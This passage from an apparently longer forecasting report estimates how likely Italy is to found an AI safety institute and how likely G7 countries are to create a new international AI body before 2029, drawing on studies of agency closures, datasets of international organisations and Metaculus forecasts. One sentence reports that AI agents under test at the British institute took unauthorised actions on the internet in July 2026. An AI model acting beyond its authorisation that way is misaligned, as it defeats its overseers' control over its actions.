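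Applying these results to AI requires care, because governments can found similar bodies at about the same time without copying one another. Regulators spread during a wave of privatisation that began in the early 1980s. A government that sold its telephone company needed someone to supervise the new owner, and several governments could have reached that conclusion separately. Similarly, a powerful new AI model can alarm many governments in the same month, so institutes that appear close together may be responses to the same event. For example, German interest in an institute grew after the debate about Claude Mythos, although five other G7 countries already had institutes that Germany could have copied.

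Founding a regulator also normally requires legislation, as it did for data protection authorities, so AI testing units should spread faster than the regulators in these studies.

*Regulation in the Age of Globalization* (Gilardi, Jordana and Levi-Faur, 2006) found that regulators had spread widely across seven sectors in 36 countries. Separate regulators had become normal in these sectors, so the results are a better guide to countries that adopt an established kind of regulator late than to the founding of new kinds of body.

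### How often American agencies close

Closures can affect both how many countries have an AI safety body and how many new ones are founded. A country whose institute opens in 2027 and closes in 2028 would have none at the end of 2028, and a government may hesitate to copy an institution that others are abandoning.

Lewis collected data on 426 agencies founded between 1946 and 1997 and found that 251 had closed by the end of that period. He gives the share as 62 per cent, but 251 out of 426 is 59 per cent, and The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* also gives 59. Closures were much rarer in the best-known evidence for the usual view that government agencies never die, the political scientist Herbert Kaufman's 1976 comparison of the agencies inside US executive departments in 1923 and 1973. Lewis reports that only 27 of Kaufman's 421 agencies had closed.

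| Study | Agencies | Closed | Closures per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kaufman | 421 that existed in 1923 or 1973 | 27 | About 0.3% of those open in 1923 |
| Lewis | 426 founded 1946–1997 | 251 | About 3.8% |

Most of the gap comes from how Kaufman chose his agencies. He counted only those that existed in 1923 or 1973, so he missed any that opened and closed between those years. The agencies he added from 1973 were open by definition, so only those from 1923 could be recorded as closed. About 15 per cent of the 1923 group had closed by 1973, which is still low but more than twice the share for his whole sample (27 out of 421). Directories of AI safety groups that list only active organisations also leave out those that have closed.

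The studies also cover different agencies. Kaufman looked only at agencies within executive departments, which may be more secure than independent agencies. Lewis included both kinds but left out those founded before 1946. He notes that agencies from before 1933 were more likely to have a statutory basis, which makes an agency harder to close.

His fairly broad definition of closing includes agencies that lost all their functions and those that changed their name, location and functions but kept their staff and some of their work. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, it gave the remaining duties to a new board in the Department of Transportation. The 59 per cent closure rate therefore reflects how often governments reorganise, and overstates how often they stop doing the work.

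### Politics and the age of an agency

In Lewis's data, agencies closed mainly because political control changed. An agency's risk of closing in a given year was about 67 per cent higher when the president was from a different party than the president in office at its founding. The risk was about twice as high when one party controlled both the presidency and Congress, because the agency's defenders then had less power to block a closure. For agencies founded when one party controlled both, the risk rose by 236 per cent when the other party later controlled both.

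Agencies founded by statute were about half as likely to close as those founded by executive action. This supports the case for giving US CAISI, the American AI institute, its own statute, although the difference may partly arise because Congress passes laws for agencies with broad support. In 2025 US CAISI had no statute, and the party opposing its founders controlled the presidency and Congress. It survived with a new name and mission, which is more reassuring than three years of survival under its founders would have been.

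The results for Britain are similar, despite its very different system of government. Between 1989 and 2012, British executive agencies were more likely to close after a change of government, prime minister or departmental minister. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, and meeting its targets did not make an agency safer. Britain's AI institute has already survived the change of governing party in 2024. Its survival may depend less on good test results than on having a minister who sees it as the government's own.

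An agency's risk of being closed also depends on its age. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, argue that the risk should start low, rise and then fall, whereas an old theory puts it highest when the agency is new and has not yet built up supporters. They reason that politicians do not know at first whether a new agency is any good, and learn mainly from occasional failures that make the news. Closing an agency is expensive and hard to undo, so politicians wait until they have seen enough. An agency that gets through this period has probably shown that it rarely fails.

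To test this, they used Lewis's data without the agencies meant to be temporary. Of the remaining 398 agencies, 227 (57 per cent) had closed. The estimated risk of closure rose and then fell, as they predicted. In the version of their model that treats each year separately, the risk was highest in years two and five, and in year five it was about double the risk in year one.

The later fall in risk is better established than the early rise. In the year-by-year results, chance alone would produce the difference between years one and five about one time in ten. The timing of the peak is also uncertain. Carpenter and Lewis put it at about five years in their summary and at 12 in their conclusion, because different versions of the model produce different estimates.

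If AI institutes follow this pattern, the oldest ones are entering their riskiest period. The British and American institutes turned three in November 2026, and Japan's will in February 2027. The British institute had a public failure in July 2026, when AI agents under test took unauthorised actions on the internet. Politicians in the model learn from events like this, but the government responded by relying on the institute more.

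Carpenter and Lewis found that agencies were less likely to close when the federal deficit was large. They attribute this to the short-run costs of closing an agency, such as severance pay and moving its duties elsewhere. The Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress closed in a year of large deficits, is an exception.

### What counts as the same agency

How a study treats renamed agencies can change its counts of both foundings and closures. Lewis counted an agency as new if it had a new name and different functions from any earlier agency. The National Archives and Records Service of 1949 counted as new, although it kept much of the character of the National Archives Establishment before it. The Social Security Administration did not count as new when it became independent in 1994, because it kept its name.

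Such rules are hard to apply to US CAISI. Its new name and mission could make it a new agency under Lewis's rule for foundings. But his rule for closures also requires a new location, and CAISI stayed inside NIST, so by that rule the old institute did not close. Applied strictly, the two rules could count two foundings and no closure for what is clearly one organisation. The British institute's change of name in 2025 raises the same problem, though its functions changed less.

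Researchers can reduce the problem by recording changes of name, staff, function and legal form separately, so that readers can decide which changes amount to a founding. Recording them separately is still easy for AI institutes, because there are few of them and most of their histories are public.

### Foundings and closures of international organisations

The standard dataset on international organisations is Correlates of War's *Intergovernmental Organizations (v3)*. It records which states belonged to which organisations from 1815 to 2014, every five years until 1965 and annually after that. The current version contains 534 organisations, according to the documentation of igoR, a software package for analysing the dataset.

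Hernangómez's *Get started with the igoR package* lists three conditions for including an organisation in the dataset: at least three member states, a permanent secretariat with a headquarters, and a full meeting of members at least once every ten years. The dataset dates an organisation's founding to the first year in which it functions, so a treaty that states have signed but not yet put into practice would not count.

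An extended version of the data, with 561 organisations founded up to 2005, gives a rough founding rate for each period:

| Period | Organisations founded | Average per decade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1815–1899 | 24 | 3 |
| 1900–1914 | 24 | 16 |
| 1915–2005 | 513 | 56 |

The average of 56 foundings per decade is the wrong base rate for a new AI body. Almost six in ten of the 561 organisations were regional, and many others had very narrow purposes, such as coordinating the export of bananas or tin. Only some had three G7 members. The rate also varied widely, with bursts of foundings after both world wars.

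Of the 561 organisations, 218 (39 per cent) had ceased to exist by 2015, at an average age of 23 years. Only 47, about 8 per cent of the 561, closed within ten years of their founding, whereas roughly a third of American agencies would close in their first decade at the rate in Lewis's data. International organisations are harder to found than national agencies but also harder to close, probably because their members have to agree to close them too.

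Here too, organisations that close are often replaced. Successors took over from 61 of the organisations that ended, and 40 merged with or became part of another organisation. Another 48 just stopped meeting. For the forecasting question, a successor to the International Network could count as new if its mandate or membership changed enough, even if most of the same people continued the same work.

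An organisation's subject also affects its chances of survival. Technical and scientific organisations were less likely to close than economic ones. Security organisations were the most likely to close, at least when the analysis treats organisations with a successor as survivors. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures, founded in 1875, still exists, as do several other technical bodies of that period. A body that compares methods for testing AI would closely resemble the Bureau. One that verified limits on AI development would be closer to a security organisation, and a conflict between its members could easily end it.

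Large organisations with worldwide membership were also more likely to survive, but this is partly because successful organisations attract members. A small coalition of G7 countries would be easier to found than a global body but, on this evidence, would probably not last as long. *The Death of Major International Organizations* identifies only 21 major organisations that have ended since 1815 and finds that major organisations close at considerably lower rates than minor ones.

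*When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that an organisation is more likely to die when a larger share of its members leave. It tends to survive, however, when its region's dominant power leaves, and many such powers later return. This is mildly encouraging for the International Network, which might continue without the United States. But the Network also depends on access to American models, while a regional trade body rarely depends on one member for access to what it studies.

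### Organisations that exist but do little

An organisation can survive without functioning. The political scientist Julia Gray found in 2018 that only about half of international economic organisations were functioning. The others were dead or what she calls zombies, which continue to exist but show little activity. Some recover, such as the Arab Maghreb Union, which stopped holding meetings in 1994 and resumed in 2012.

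The Correlates of War data can't show this well, because an organisation counts as existing until it has been inactive for ten years. An AI body founded in 2027 that held one meeting and then did nothing would still count as existing in 2036. It would also count as a success in a forecasting question that covers only founding.

Researchers could instead judge AI institutes by their activity, such as how many models they tested in the past year or how many evaluations they published. That would be harder for bodies that keep their results secret, as US CAISI may now be doing.

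### The shift to informal bodies

Treaty organisations are becoming a smaller share of international bodies. *Cooperation under Autonomy* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2020) lists 149 informal intergovernmental organisations, from the Concert of Europe in 1815 to recent groups such as the G20. To be included, a group must have at least three member states, an explicit shared purpose and repeated meetings of senior officials, and must have begun without a treaty or a permanent secretariat.

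States founded only three of these informal bodies in the nineteenth century. Their number began to rise quickly in the 1980s and was still rising in the late 2010s, while the number of formal organisations levelled off in the 1990s. Vabulas and Snidal suggest that better electronic communication helped, since officials can now coordinate without a headquarters. Governments also keep more control when there is no secretariat with its own views.

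Security is the main subject of 32 per cent of the informal bodies and 4 per cent of the formal ones. Governments seem to prefer informal arrangements when they want to share sensitive information without accepting binding duties. This suits AI testing, because results about cyberattacks or biological weapons are often secret. The G7 countries and Russia also belong to more informal bodies than any other states, between 47 and 59 each. If several G7 governments set up an AI safety body together, it is more likely to be informal than formal.

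The rise is probably somewhat smaller than the figures show, because informal bodies leave few records and those from before the internet are harder to find. Vabulas and Snidal acknowledge this but think there really were very few informal bodies in the nineteenth century, when senior officials could not easily travel to regular meetings. The figures for formal organisations are also incomplete, since they exclude bodies created by other international organisations, and most new ones are created this way.

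Only 19 of the 149 informal bodies, or 13 per cent, had closed without a replacement by 2017, compared with more than a third of formal organisations. Vabulas and Snidal warn that the informal bodies are younger and have had less time to close. A rough calculation suggests that this age difference explains most of the gap. The 94 bodies that were still purely informal had an average age of 19, or about 1,800 years combined. Including the other bodies would raise that total, so the 19 closures amount to at most about 1 per cent a year. Formal organisations also closed at about 1 per cent a year in their first two decades.

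A body that starts informally may later acquire a secretariat or a treaty, as 36 of the 149 did. Those that gained both took more than 20 years on average. Governments should not count on the International Network becoming a treaty organisation before 2029.

### The AI bodies that these datasets would miss

Hardly any of the new AI bodies would appear in the datasets. The six G7 institutes are not regulators, so Jordana and colleagues would have had no reason to include them. Lewis excluded research and advisory bodies, as well as offices too small to be listed in the US government's official manual, and so would probably have excluded a small unit inside NIST.

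The International Network fits neither of the two international datasets. It is not a formal organisation because it has no permanent secretariat, and Vabulas and Snidal exclude networks of lower-level officials who deal mainly with technical questions, as the Network mostly does. The UN's scientific panel would not count either, because the General Assembly created it. China's World AI Cooperation Organization is the clearest candidate for the formal dataset, once it opens and has a working secretariat.

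These exclusions are sensible for the researchers' purposes, but they make it hard to say how often governments found small technical bodies. The true rate must be higher than these data suggest, because the excluded bodies were founded too. The effect on closure rates is less clear. Lewis, who measured size by whether an agency had its own line in the budget, found no significant difference in closure rates between agencies with one and those without, although small agencies are supposedly easier to close because few people would miss them.

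Vabulas and Snidal list 149 groups that met their definition of an informal body and at least 235 that nearly did. A slightly looser definition could therefore more than double the number of foundings counted.

Most of the data are old or come from one country. The statistical studies of agency closures reviewed by Greasley and Hanretty (2016) rely heavily on the United States, where Congress can keep an agency open against a president's wishes. A prime minister with a parliamentary majority faces less resistance to closing one. The main data on regulators end in 2007, those on formal international organisations in 2014 and those on their closures in 2015. All three end before any country had an AI safety institute for other governments to copy.

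## Calculating founding rates from the AI record

A founding rate for AI safety bodies has to come from their own short record. Five G7 countries have followed Britain in setting one up, Italy has not, and governments have set up at most two international bodies of the relevant kind. Most of the uncertainty in the rate comes from deciding what to count and when to start counting.

### Italy's chance of founding an institute

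The observation period starts in November 2023, when Britain opened the first institute. The count excludes that institute because a period defined to start at a founding always includes it, so that founding is not evidence of how often others follow. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) make the same correction in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule* for a record of pandemics that begins with the earliest known one.

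Counting from November 2023, the wait for an institute was roughly 3 months each in the United States and Japan, 12 in Canada, 15 in France and 31 in Germany. Italy has gone 37 months without one, so its wait is censored. This gives five foundings in 101 country-months, a rate of 0.0495 per country per month, or 0.59 per year.

A rate of 0.59 a year does not mean a 59 per cent chance. If Italy has a 4.95 per cent chance of founding an institute in any given month, its chance of getting through twelve months without one is 0.9505<sup>12</sup>, or 54 per cent, which leaves 46 per cent for a founding. Dividing the year into ever shorter periods leads to the standard formula:

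chance of a founding = 1 − e<sup>−(rate × time)</sup>

For one year at a rate of 0.59, the formula gives 45 per cent.

The waiting times used to calculate this figure end at different founding stages. The three months for the United States run until the government named a director, and the twelve for Canada run until the launch, but the 31 for Germany run only until the National Security Council's decision. The table shows the calculation for each stage separately.

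| Months from November 2023 | Mixed stages | Announcement | Start of work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 3 | 0 | 12 |
| Japan | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Canada | 12 | 5 | 12 |
| France | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Germany | 31 | 31 | 33 |
| Italy (no institute yet) | 37 | 37 | 37 |
| Total | 101 | 89 | 112 |
| Founding rate per year | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Italy's chance within a year | 45% | 49% | 41% |

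Dating organisations from the start of work lowers the result by only four percentage points. Most of that drop comes from the United States, where staff were in place by autumn 2024. Germany's delay between decision and operation adds only two months. France has no separate date for the start of work, so its figure does not change.

The United States has a wait of zero in the announcement column, so it can hardly have been a follower. If we count it as a second originator and leave it out, there are four foundings in 89 country-months, and the chance for Italy is 42 per cent.

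Other choices affect the estimate more. Counting from April 2023, when Britain announced the taskforce that became its institute, adds six months to each country's wait and lowers Italy's chance to 35 per cent. Leaving Italy, the censored case, out of the calculation would wrongly raise the estimate to 61 per cent.

### Eager countries went first

Four of the five foundings came in the first 15 months. From February 2025, just after France announced its institute, only Germany and Italy had none. Germany founded one 16 months later, and Italy still has none after 22 months, so there has been one founding in 38 country-months. At that rate, 0.32 a year, Italy has a 27 per cent chance of founding one within a year, instead of 45 per cent.

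The average founding rate can fall even if no government loses interest. Suppose three countries are eager, with a constant founding rate of 2 a year each, and three are reluctant, with a constant rate of 0.3. The average rate among countries still without an institute starts at 1.15. After a year, most of the eager countries have founded one, and the average among the rest has dropped to about 0.56. After two years it is 0.35, close to the reluctant countries' rate. Italy, after 37 months of waiting, is much more likely to be a reluctant country than an eager one, so the lower figure is a better estimate for it.

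The evidence for a real decline is weak, though. If the rate had been constant, each of the five foundings would have had a 38 in 101 chance of falling in the later period, and one or none of them would have fallen there about 38 per cent of the time. The later period also starts right after a founding, and it is easy to choose such a date once the record is known.

These rates also give a rough estimate of when Italy might found an institute. At 0.59 a year, it has an even chance of doing so by February 2028, and at 0.32 a year, by February 2029. Both dates assume that Italy will found one eventually.

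### A new international body before 2029

Two AI bodies with at least three G7 members have started since the beginning of 2018: the Global Partnership on AI, which Canada and France proposed that year, and the International Network. Two foundings in nine years is a rate of 0.22 a year. For the period from 5 December 2026 to the end of 2028, about 2.07 years, the formula gives a 37 per cent chance of another founding.

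Whether either body should count is debatable. Counting only the Network lowers the chance to 21 per cent. The count could also start earlier, because governments could have created an AI body before anyone proposed one. Counting both bodies from 2012 gives 24 per cent.

A strict forecaster would count neither, leaving no foundings in the 3.1 years since November 2023. The method used for Italy would then give a rate of zero, which wrongly implies that a founding is impossible.

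The traditional remedy is Laplace's rule of succession. After *N* trials with *S* successes, it puts the chance of success in the next trial at (*S* + 1)/(*N* + 2), as if there had been one extra success and one extra failure. But time has no natural division into trials. If a trial is a year, three years without a new organisation imply a 33 per cent chance of at least one in the next two years. If a trial is a month, 37 months without one imply a 40 per cent chance in the next 25 months. The difference comes mostly from the choice of unit, which should not affect the answer.

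Sevilla and Erdil solve this by treating time as continuous. They start from a distribution of possible founding rates that stays the same whether one measures time in days or decades, and then update it on the record. With no events on record that calculation also fails to give a usable answer, so they add one imaginary event, a "virtual success". A more general version of their formula lets the size of this addition vary:

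chance of a founding = 1 − (*T* / (*T* + *t*))<sup>*a*</sup>

Here *T* is the 3.1 years that have passed without a founding, and *t* is the 2.07 years still to come. The exponent *a* is the number of virtual foundings added to the record. After *T* years with no foundings, the estimated rate is *a*/*T*, so setting *a* to 1 means assuming 0.32 foundings a year, and setting it to 0.5 means assuming 0.16.

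The fraction *T*/(*T* + *t*) is 3.1/5.17, or 0.60. With *a* = 1, the chance of a new body before 2029 is 40 per cent. With *a* = 0.5, a common choice called the Jeffreys prior, it is 23 per cent.

The record doesn't favour either value of *a*, so the answer depends mostly on which one we assume. Three years without a founding make a very high rate unlikely, but they do little to distinguish a rate of one in ten years from one in a hundred. The choice of *a* would matter less if the record contained some foundings. With two in nine years, moving *a* from 0 to 1 would change the answer from 34 to 46 per cent, and with twenty in ninety years, only from 37 to 38 per cent.

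Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule does badly when the observation period is short and there are good reasons to expect a long wait. For example, if the observation period starts in mid-September 2026, when Prime Minister Carney suggested a technology stability board, *T* is 0.22 years. With *a* = 1, the formula then gives a 90 per cent chance of a new body before 2029, only because the observation period is so short.

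A better approach uses outside knowledge. Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* does this to estimate when someone will develop artificial general intelligence. The forecaster chooses four inputs: the chance of success in the first trial, the number of virtual successes, the starting date, and the length of a trial. As Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains, the number of virtual successes determines how quickly the estimate should change as evidence comes in.

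The history of atomic energy could supply the outside knowledge. Governments opened an international atomic agency 12 years after Hiroshima. Counting that as one founding in 12 years and adding the 3.1 years without a founding for AI gives *T* = 15.1 years and *a* = 1, which lowers the chance to 12 per cent. That is probably too low, because the atomic agency needed a treaty and the agreement of two hostile superpowers, and a new AI body might need neither.

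| Record used | Foundings | Years | Chance before 2029 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Global Partnership and International Network | 2 | 9 | 37% |
| International Network only | 1 | 9 | 21% |
| Neither, since November 2023, *a* = 1 | 0 | 3.1 | 40% |
| Neither, since November 2023, *a* = 0.5 | 0 | 3.1 | 23% |
| Neither, since June 2018, *a* = 1 | 0 | 8.5 | 20% |
| Atomic precedent plus the years since November 2023 | 1 | 15.1 | 12% |

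The 37 and 40 per cent results in this table are similar by coincidence. One calculation includes the International Network as a founding, while the other includes no foundings from the years in which it began.

### Tiny samples and clustered dates

The 45 per cent chance of a founding in Italy within a year is very uncertain because it rests on only five foundings. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for a count of five runs from 1.6 to 11.7, which puts the chance anywhere from 18 to 75 per cent. If the estimate uses only the single founding since February 2025, the interval for that chance runs from under 1 per cent to 83 per cent.

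That makes the second decimal place of any rate meaningless. The calculation is still useful because people otherwise usually rely on an impression of the same six countries, without calculating anything. It rules out very confident answers in either direction and shows which assumptions are worth arguing about.

Clustering is harder to deal with. The formula treats each founding as a separate event that could happen in any month, but most of the announcements fell close to summits. According to Araujo and colleagues, the process leading to the Bletchley summit heavily influenced the British, American and Japanese institutes. If those three foundings were effectively one decision, the sample of independent events is even smaller than it looks.

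One way to allow for this is to leave out the American and Japanese institutes. That leaves three foundings (Canada, France and Germany) in 95 country-months, including the months Italy has gone without an institute, and lowers the chance that Italy founds one within a year to 32 per cent. Clustering also makes the chance uneven over the year, so a forecaster should go lower than the figure the formula gives if the deadline falls just before a summit, and higher if it falls just after.

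### The choice of reference class

Italy can be grouped with G7 members, with countries that signed the Seoul statement on AI safety institutes, or with countries that usually set up new public bodies late. Each group implies a different founding rate. This is the reference-class problem, and more data wouldn't remove it.

| Reference class | Foundings | Total waiting time | Italy's chance within a year |
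| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All six G7 followers | 5 | 101 months | 45% |
| Seoul signatories with no institute or decision in May 2024 | 4 | 87 months | 42% |
| G7 followers without the United States and Japan | 3 | 95 months | 32% |
| G7 countries still waiting in February 2025 | 1 | 38 months | 27% |
| G7 followers, counting only new organisations | 3 | 129 months | 24% |
| Last G7 country to act on earlier technologies | 2 | 13.5 years | 14% |
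| All G7 followers on earlier technologies | 21 | 478 years | 4% |

The last row is the easiest to reject because it consists mostly of regulators and other bodies that needed a law, and it averages over decades in which few people cared about the subject. The row above it is comparable in one respect, since it measures how long the seventh country took to follow the sixth. But it has only three cases, and the lack of an American data protection authority accounts for most of the waiting time.

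The row for new organisations counts France and Germany as not yet having founded one, because both linked existing agencies instead. If Italy acts, it will probably do the same, so this figure is too low for the chance that Italy sets up any institute and perhaps too high for the chance that it founds a new organisation.

The definition of an institute can also raise the estimate. According to Pralle and colleagues, the Seoul statement describes the work of such institutes as safety research, testing "and/or" developing guidance. On that wording, an Italian agency that published guidance on the safety of advanced models might qualify without testing any. AI4I, a research institute founded by the Italian government, would not qualify because it does applied research meant to help industry and economic growth. Anyone who counted it because of its name would conclude that all seven countries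 already have an institute.

Based on these classes together, 25 to 35 per cent seems a reasonable estimate for Italy within a year. This gives most weight to countries where founding had already been slow, and some to the possibility that the apparent slowdown is due to chance.

### Saturation

Five followers founded institutes in 37 months, a pace of about 1.6 a year for the group. Only Italy still has no institute, so extending that pace to the end of 2028 would wrongly predict three more. The founding rate avoids this mistake because it applies to each country still without an institute. The expected number of foundings therefore falls as countries found institutes, and will be zero once Italy has one.

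G7 governments could still create AI safety bodies after that, either by adding a second one with a different task, as Britain has done with its biosecurity lab, or by replacing an old one. Those foundings would need a separate calculation that starts from a new date and again counts all seven countries as yet to found such a body. Adding them to the present count would make the spread of institutes look endless.

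International bodies have no such ceiling, since governments can create as many as they like. But an existing body can reduce the demand for another. If ministers are content to give new tasks to the International Network, a new body is less likely to be founded now than before the Network existed, and a rate based on all nine years will be too high. Governments may instead decide that the Network is too weak and that they need something stronger, in which case the rate will be too low.

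### Updating on the news

A base rate does not account for current circumstances. To adjust it for a piece of news, a forecaster can estimate the likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely that news would be if an organisation were about to be founded than if it were not. The forecaster then converts the starting probability into odds, multiplies by the ratio, and converts the result back into a probability.

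We start by assuming a 30 per cent probability of a new international body before 2029, which is odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. In September 2026 Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had discussed a technology stability board with G7 counterparts. A body with three G7 members can hardly be founded without such talks, so we assume they precede 90 per cent of foundings. Ministers also discuss bodies that are never founded, so we assume such talks occur in 45 per cent of similar periods that end without a founding. The likelihood ratio is then 2, which raises the odds to 0.86 and the probability to 46 per cent.

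Both percentages are guesses because nobody keeps a list of failed proposals, so the ratio should stay modest. Talks feel like strong evidence mainly because the successful ones are easy to remember.

On 1 September, however, a White House official said the United States would ask the G20 not to create new institutions for governing AI (Stan 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). If opposition like this is half as common before a founding as when no founding follows, the odds fall back to 0.43 and the probability to 30 per cent. The true adjustment may be smaller, because the G20's position would not bind a smaller coalition and the base rate already partly reflects American resistance, since the United States held out against the Global Partnership for more than a year. But the United States is due to chair the G7 in 2027, which makes a G7 initiative that year less likely.

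The G7's digital ministers discussed frontier AI on 20 October. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese account of the chair's statement, describes several options for closer coordination. One was a dedicated high-level group to connect the G7's separate channels on digital policy, cybersecurity, finance and foreign affairs. The ministers did not decide to set it up, and the chair's statement favours using existing work, including that of the International Network and the OECD.

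How that meeting should change a forecast depends on the definition of an organisation. A strict definition would exclude a group of senior officials without its own head or budget, so a forecaster using one should lower their estimate slightly because the ministers preferred existing bodies. A forecaster who counts informal groups should raise theirs. The ministers did not oppose all new bodies, since they plan further talks on a French proposal for an international platform to study online risks to young people.

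Several later items are weaker evidence than they seem, because Carney and Solomon were both already campaigning for a board in September. In November Carney called the lack of global governance of AI an "enormous risk" (Euronews, *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an 'enormous risk'*, 2026). On 3 December Solomon told reporters that a global AI safety board needed to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026). Doubling the odds for each of the three statements would raise the probability from 30 to 77 per cent, even though no second government had agreed to anything.

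UN Secretary-General António Guterres's appeal is more independent evidence. On 23 November, at the end of a summit in Barbados, he asked member states to begin discussions on a multilateral framework for AI risks, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). But this evidence is weaker, because a framework need not include an organisation and Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

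A joint announcement by three G7 governments, with a host city and a budget, would justify a much larger likelihood ratio. If such an announcement were ten times as likely before a founding as otherwise, it would raise the probability of a founding from 30 per cent to 81 per cent.

Recent news from Italy mostly concerns the duties of existing bodies. In June 2026 the government approved a draft decree that gives its digital and cybersecurity agencies roles under the EU's AI Act, according to Legance's *Italy* (2026). This makes a separate institute a little less likely, but it strengthens the cybersecurity agency, which could later take on model testing. The same month, a 13-member committee began updating the national AI strategy. Alessio Butti, the government's undersecretary for innovation, described its aim as development, trust and responsible innovation (Radiocor's *Governo*). The new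 strategy would be a natural place to announce an institute, but until a draft mentions one, the committee is reason to move Italy's estimate by a few percentage points at most.

The forecast should also be updated when no new body is founded. If no new international body exists by December 2027, *T* will be 4.1 years and *t* will be 1.07. The chance of one being founded before 2029 will then fall from 40 to 21 per cent with *a* = 1, and from 23 to 11 per cent with *a* = 0.5.

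## Forecasts of a new international AI safety organisation

In July 2026 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 35 per cent chance that a new international AI safety organisation with at least three G7 countries would exist before 2029, down from 49 per cent six weeks earlier, in June. The estimates calculated from past foundings ranged from 12 to 40 per cent, which includes the July figure but not the June one. The July forecast is the latest dated one, and it predates both Canada's proposal for a technology stability board and the Paris declaration on AI safety of 9 November.

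### Which bodies would count

The Metaculus question asks for "participation" from three G7 countries, which is looser than membership and might cover a government that only sends observers.

Forecasters were still giving 35 per cent 20 months after the International Network's launch, so they evidently don't think it has settled the question. Either it is too old to count or it is not an organisation. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) gives some support to the second explanation, since it calls the member institutes "technical organisations" but presents the Network as the start of "a new phase of international cooperation". A second network of the same kind would count if age is the only problem, but not if a network is not an organisation, in which case a stability board without its own staff might not count either.

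China's World AI Cooperation Organization does not meet the membership requirement, because at most two G7 governments can have signed. MITSMR Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* names six of the founders, none of them in the G7, and mentions another ten African and twelve Asian countries. That leaves one of the 29 unidentified, which could be a G7 country, and Japan, the only G7 country in Asia, could be among the twelve.

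Canada's board would still need two more G7 members. The high-level group that G7 digital ministers discussed in October would include all seven countries, but it might only be a committee of their officials. Three of the four G7 channels it would link deal with cybersecurity, according to 春夏冬.

Earlier Metaculus questions don't show whether Metaculus would rule strictly or leniently. *Will top institutions participating in the UK’s global AI Safety Summit* was about whether those institutions would make "concrete and meaningful commitments". It resolved No, although companies at Bletchley had agreed to support independent testing of their next models. *Will the Global Partnership on AI be active by the following years?* resolved Yes for 2026, two years after the partnership's members merged it with the OECD's AI programme.

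### Canada's institute on Manifold

Manifold is a website where people bet play money on questions that other users write, and the price serves as a probability. Its market *Will Canada have an AI Safety Institute before the end of 2025?* shows how much a founding date can depend on the criteria. The Canadian government launched its institute on 12 November 2024, but the market stayed open for another eleven months.

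The question's creator wanted public evidence of an agency comparable to the American and British ones. A government website would probably be enough if it named the agency's leaders, had a careers page and included at least one publication. A bare page would suggest the government was still setting up the agency, so it probably would not be enough.

A page for the institute did appear, and The Globe and Mail reported the launch. One trader found no names on the page and decided not to count it. Another, who had bet on No, couldn't get it to load. In October 2025 a trader checked an updated version and found none of the three things the market's creator had given as examples: a list of staff, a careers page and publications. The trader did find a public consultation, a call for applications from researchers and a contribution of one million dollars to a project of the British institute, and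 agreed that this was enough. The market resolved Yes on 11 October 2025.

Using the October date would lengthen Canada's wait in the founding-rate calculation from 12 months to 23, which would lower Italy's chance of founding an institute within a year only slightly, from 45 to 41 per cent. But if the market's deadline had been the end of 2024, the choice of date would have determined the answer. The same could happen with an international body that leaders announce in late 2028 and staff in 2029.

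### The forecast since September 2025

| Date | Chance before 2029 | Forecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 September 2025 | Near 52% | Unknown |
| Later in September 2025 | 46% | Probably 34 |
| 3 October 2025 | 40% | Probably 40 |
| 15 October 2025 | 40% | Probably 44 |
| 4 June 2026 | 49% | 90 |
| 19 July 2026 | 35% | 86 |

Most of these readings come from the pages for other questions, because Metaculus lists similar questions alongside each other. The two October readings appear on the pages for Metaculus' *Will Extinction Rebellion, or a splinter group, be declared a terrorist organisation* (2019) and RyanBeck's *How many of the AI developers who published safety policies* (2023). The counts for autumn 2025 are unlabelled and most likely refer to forecasters.

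The first figure is inferred from Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 52.00% on 2025-09-11* (2025), which opened on 3 September. The threshold in such questions is usually at or near the current forecast. Participants gave a 43 per cent chance that the forecast would be above 52 per cent on 11 September, and it was not.

Some decline is normal as a deadline approaches. If 52 per cent was right in September 2025 and the founding rate stayed constant, the chance would have dropped to about 42 per cent by July 2026 without any news. But the forecast fell by 14 percentage points in the six weeks from June to July 2026, and this effect accounts for less than two of them. No reason was given for that fall or for the rise before it. The number of forecasters also roughly doubled between October and June, so the earlier and later forecasts may partly reflect the views of different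 people.

Metaculus does list four general reasons that bear on the forecast:

| Reason | Listed effect on the chance |
| --- | --- |
| The US may actively oppose AI safety agreements | Lowers it |
| David Sacks opposes AI safety regulations | Lowers it |
| AI-related disasters could force cooperation | Raises it |
| The US opposes international AI oversight | Raises it |

The first and last reasons are nearly the same fact, but they are listed with opposite effects. The last label may be a mistake. It would make sense if American opposition pushed other governments to build something of their own, as Canada has since proposed, but the list doesn't include that argument. Sacks is an investor whom President Trump appointed as his adviser on AI, so three of the four reasons concern the United States. None of the four concerns what the other six G7 governments want, although any three of them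 could found a qualifying body by themselves.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, supports the argument about disasters made on Metaculus. It argues that rapid progress towards global governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis. That is plausible for a worldwide agreement, but it is a weaker reason to expect a new organisation, because governments have often responded to crises by giving an existing body more to do, as they did with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) after Chernobyl.

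### Can an agency like the IAEA be almost as likely?

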